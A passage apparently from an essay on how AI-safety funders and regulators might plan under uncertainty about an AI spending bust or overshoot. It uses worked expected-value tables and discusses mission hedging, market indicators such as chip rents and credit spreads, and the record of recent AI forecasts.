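Suppose a planner can fund only one of three projects. The payoffs below are invented points of benefit. The last two columns give each project's expected value under two sets of probabilities, each listed in the order bust, near projections, overshoot. A mild shortfall counts as "near projections".

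| Project | Bust | Near projections | Overshoot | Value at 30%, 45%, 25% | Value at 50%, 35%, 15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ready-drafted reporting rules | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Fund to buy cheap compute for safety research | 10 | 1 | 0 | 3.45 | 5.35 |
| Fast verification work | 1 | 4 | 9 | 4.35 | 3.25 |

The compute fund's 3.45, for example, is 0.30 × 10 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.

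Verification is the best project and the compute fund the worst under one set of probabilities, and their positions reverse under the other. A change of less than 20 points is enough for the compute fund to overtake verification. If the chance of an overshoot stays at 25%, this happens once the chance of a bust rises from 30% to more than 37.5%, and two well-informed people could easily disagree by more than those 7.5 points. If the chance of an overshoot is only 15%, the reporting rules are the best choice whenever the chance of a bust is between 25% and 35%.

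A planner could split the budget equally between the compute fund and verification. If benefits are proportional to money, the split is worth the average of the two projects, which is 3.90 or 4.30 depending on which set of probabilities is right. Splitting still limits the loss from a bad estimate. If the second set of probabilities is right, a planner who puts everything into verification loses 2.10 points, while one who splits the money loses 1.05.

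In practice, the first half of a budget often achieves more than the second. If half the money buys 70% of the benefit, splitting the budget is worth 5.46 under one set of probabilities and 6.02 under the other, more than any single project in either case. But splitting works badly when a project needs a minimum amount of money. For example, half a compute fund might be too small to rent a useful cluster.

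### Deciding later

Planners can do even better if they can wait to see which path spending takes. Someone who knew the path in advance would score 10 points in a bust, 4 if spending stayed near projections and 9 in an overshoot. Under the first set of probabilities, that averages 7.05 points, 2.70 more than the best project chosen without knowing the path.

Real planners can get only part of this gain, because some work is less valuable if it starts late. Suppose a funder spends the equivalent of 0.5 points preparing the compute fund and uses it only in a bust. If there is no bust, the funder starts verification late and gets half its payoff. This plan is worth about 4.5 points at the first set of probabilities and 5.9 at the second, slightly more than the best single project in each case. If starting late reduced the payoff by three quarters, the plan would be worth only 3.5 at the first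 set, and the funder would do better to start verification immediately.

Planners should begin slow work early and hold off on work they can start quickly. Stronger ways of checking a chip's location could take about four years to develop, while a funder with a contract ready could probably rent idle chips within weeks.

### Mission hedging and its opposite

Mission hedging means holding assets that gain value when the problem a funder works on gets worse. A foundation worried about rapid AI progress might buy shares in AI companies. If an overshoot sped up progress and raised share prices, the foundation would have more money to give away as the danger grew.

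A funder who thinks money does most good in a bust should do the opposite and hold assets that would keep or gain value in one, such as cash, government bonds, or options that pay out when AI shares fall. After a bust, compute would be cheap, laid-off researchers would be looking for work, and donors who own AI shares would have less to give.

Suppose an overshoot and a bust are equally likely, and a funder can choose among three portfolios, each worth $100 million on average. The last two columns show the average benefit, where one unit is the benefit of $1 million spent at the ordinary rate.

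| Portfolio | Value in an overshoot | Value in a bust | Benefit if money does twice as much good in an overshoot | Benefit if money does twice as much good in a bust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI shares | $160 million | $40 million | 180 | 120 |
| Cash | $100 million | $100 million | 150 | 150 |
| Assets that gain in a bust | $40 million | $160 million | 120 | 180 |

The example assumes that AI shares follow the danger closely, which they may not. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* tested this with data up to 2022 and estimated that a simple hedge would have a correlation with AI progress of 0.3 at best, which means share returns would account for only about 9% of the variation in progress. Semiconductor shares correlated with benchmark results only slightly more than the whole US stock market did (0.17 against 0.15). Under most of the assumptions tested,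 an extra dollar did more good in a diversified portfolio with some borrowing than in a hedge.

The essay also explains why money might do less good when AI moves fast. If progress is so rapid that safety researchers have little chance of finishing in time, an extra grant is unlikely to change the outcome. That would favour the opposite strategy, which the essay calls mission leverage. But its assumptions about how much good money does at different speeds of progress are, by its own account, largely made up.

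Investors can now buy shares in Anthropic, a more direct bet on AI than anything on the market in 2022. But AI companies' profits could fall while capabilities improve quickly, which would leave a mission hedger with less money in a dangerous period.

Concentrating on volatile shares also lowers compound growth for a given average return. Compound growth is roughly the average yearly return minus half the variance. If the whole market and AI shares both return 6.1% in an average year, but with standard deviations of 15% and 30%, the market grows about 5% a year and the AI shares only 1.6%.

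Funders should also consider what others in the field own. Some large safety donors already hold a lot of AI stock, so the field is hedged against an overshoot but exposed to a bust. A new funder would probably add more by holding diversified assets and cash. Buying options against a crash is harder to justify, because the buyer pays for them repeatedly and loses that money each time no crash comes.

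### Early indicators

| Indicator | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending guidance | How much the largest buyers plan to spend in the coming quarters | Whether a cut comes from weak demand or late deliveries |
| Chip rental prices | Whether chips are becoming scarcer, often within days | Whether a fall in price comes from new supply or fewer customers |
| Credit spreads | Which companies may struggle to borrow | Whether they will default, or whether AI is useful |
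| Utilisation | How many chips have paying customers | Whether customers need the chips they rent |
| Cancelled projects | How much planned capacity won't arrive | Whether the cause was money, power, permits or local opposition |

Spending guidance changes only about once a quarter, and companies can revise it. Rental prices move faster but are noisy. For example, the advertised H100 price that EconoTimes reported for mid-October 2026 came from only 36 listings.

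Chip rents can be hard to interpret, as they were in late November. They had risen over the year, but The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in the preceding weeks. According to Parekh, Anthropic handed back chips and SpaceX cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by nearly 30%. That could be the start of a bust, but he also suggests that tighter limits on Chinese companies' remote use of chips may be freeing capacity for American developers. In that case, rents could fall even if American demand held up.

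Planners can also track the prices customers pay for AI and how much they spend on it, because usage alone can hide a slowdown in spending. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that the price of tokens fell in 2026 while chip rents rose. Businesses used much more AI, but growth in their spending on it slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most.

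A credit spread is the extra return that investors demand for lending to a risky borrower. It is often measured by the yearly price of insurance against default. In October this price reached a record for US technology companies, according to Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026). *AI还在疯狂烧钱，华尔街开始担心* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, gives Oracle's price as 2.88% of the insured debt per year and CoreWeave's as more than 10%. If lenders lost 60% in a default, those prices would correspond to yearly default rates of 4.8% and about 17%. The true risks are probably lower, because sellers also charge for bearing uncertainty.

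Reported utilisation can stay high after demand has weakened. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, an article in The Information, cites brokers who said some start-ups had more servers than they could use. The cloud companies that own those servers would still count them as rented.

Cancelled projects take longer to appear, and planners need to know why each one was cancelled. A project that fails for lack of electricity or a permit doesn't show that demand is weak. But Brookings, a US think tank, warns that long delays could put revenue at risk, so an electricity shortage could still push an indebted company towards default.

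Some analysts combine several measures. Fortune (2025) describes a dashboard by the technology analyst Azeem Azhar, who counts how many of five gauges are in a danger zone. The gauges cover strain on the economy, strain on the industry, revenue growth, share valuations and the quality of funding. Counting is simple, but several gauges can enter the danger zone for the same reason.

A short calculation shows how far one warning should move a planner. Suppose an indicator gives a warning before 80% of busts, but also 30% of the time when no bust is coming. Someone who started with a 30% chance of a bust should raise it to:

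(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 53%

In the worked example, one warning raises the chance to 53%, which is enough to make the compute fund the best project. With no warning, the chance would fall to 11%. A second warning would raise it from 53% to 75% if the two indicators were independent, but rents and credit spreads often respond to the same news, so the real increase would be smaller.

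Planners don't always need to identify the path before acting. A safety funder could agree in advance to rent chips whenever the rental price of an H100 stays below $2 an hour for a month. That rule might have led it to rent chips in October 2025, when the price was $1.70 in the middle of a boom, but they would still have been a bargain. A regulator planning a register of resold chips should instead watch for loan defaults and repossessions, since low rental prices alone don't mean that chips are being resold.

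### The record of AI forecasts

The track record of recent AI forecasts gives planners good reason to doubt their own probabilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took 6 to 18 months.

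The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

He also made five formal forecasts in August 2025. Outcomes stayed within his stated ranges for three, and progress was much faster than he predicted for the other two. For example, he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Five forecasts are too few to judge his ranges, though. If he meant them as 80% ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still miss at least two out of five about 26% of the time.

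Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were mostly close. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but the forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low.

Revenue forecasts are more relevant to spending, and their record is mixed. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. His median forecast of $225 billion for all leading developers by the end of the year may be too high.

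None of these results tests whether anyone can predict a bust. Business spending on AI slowed in the same year that capabilities beat expectations, so faster capability progress alone doesn't justify raising the probability of a spending overshoot. A planner who puts the chance of a bust at 30% should check whether the plan still makes sense at 15% and at 50%, and revise the estimate each quarter when the large companies report their results. Most of the capability forecasts were too slow, so planners should also start multi-year work earlier than their own best guess suggests.
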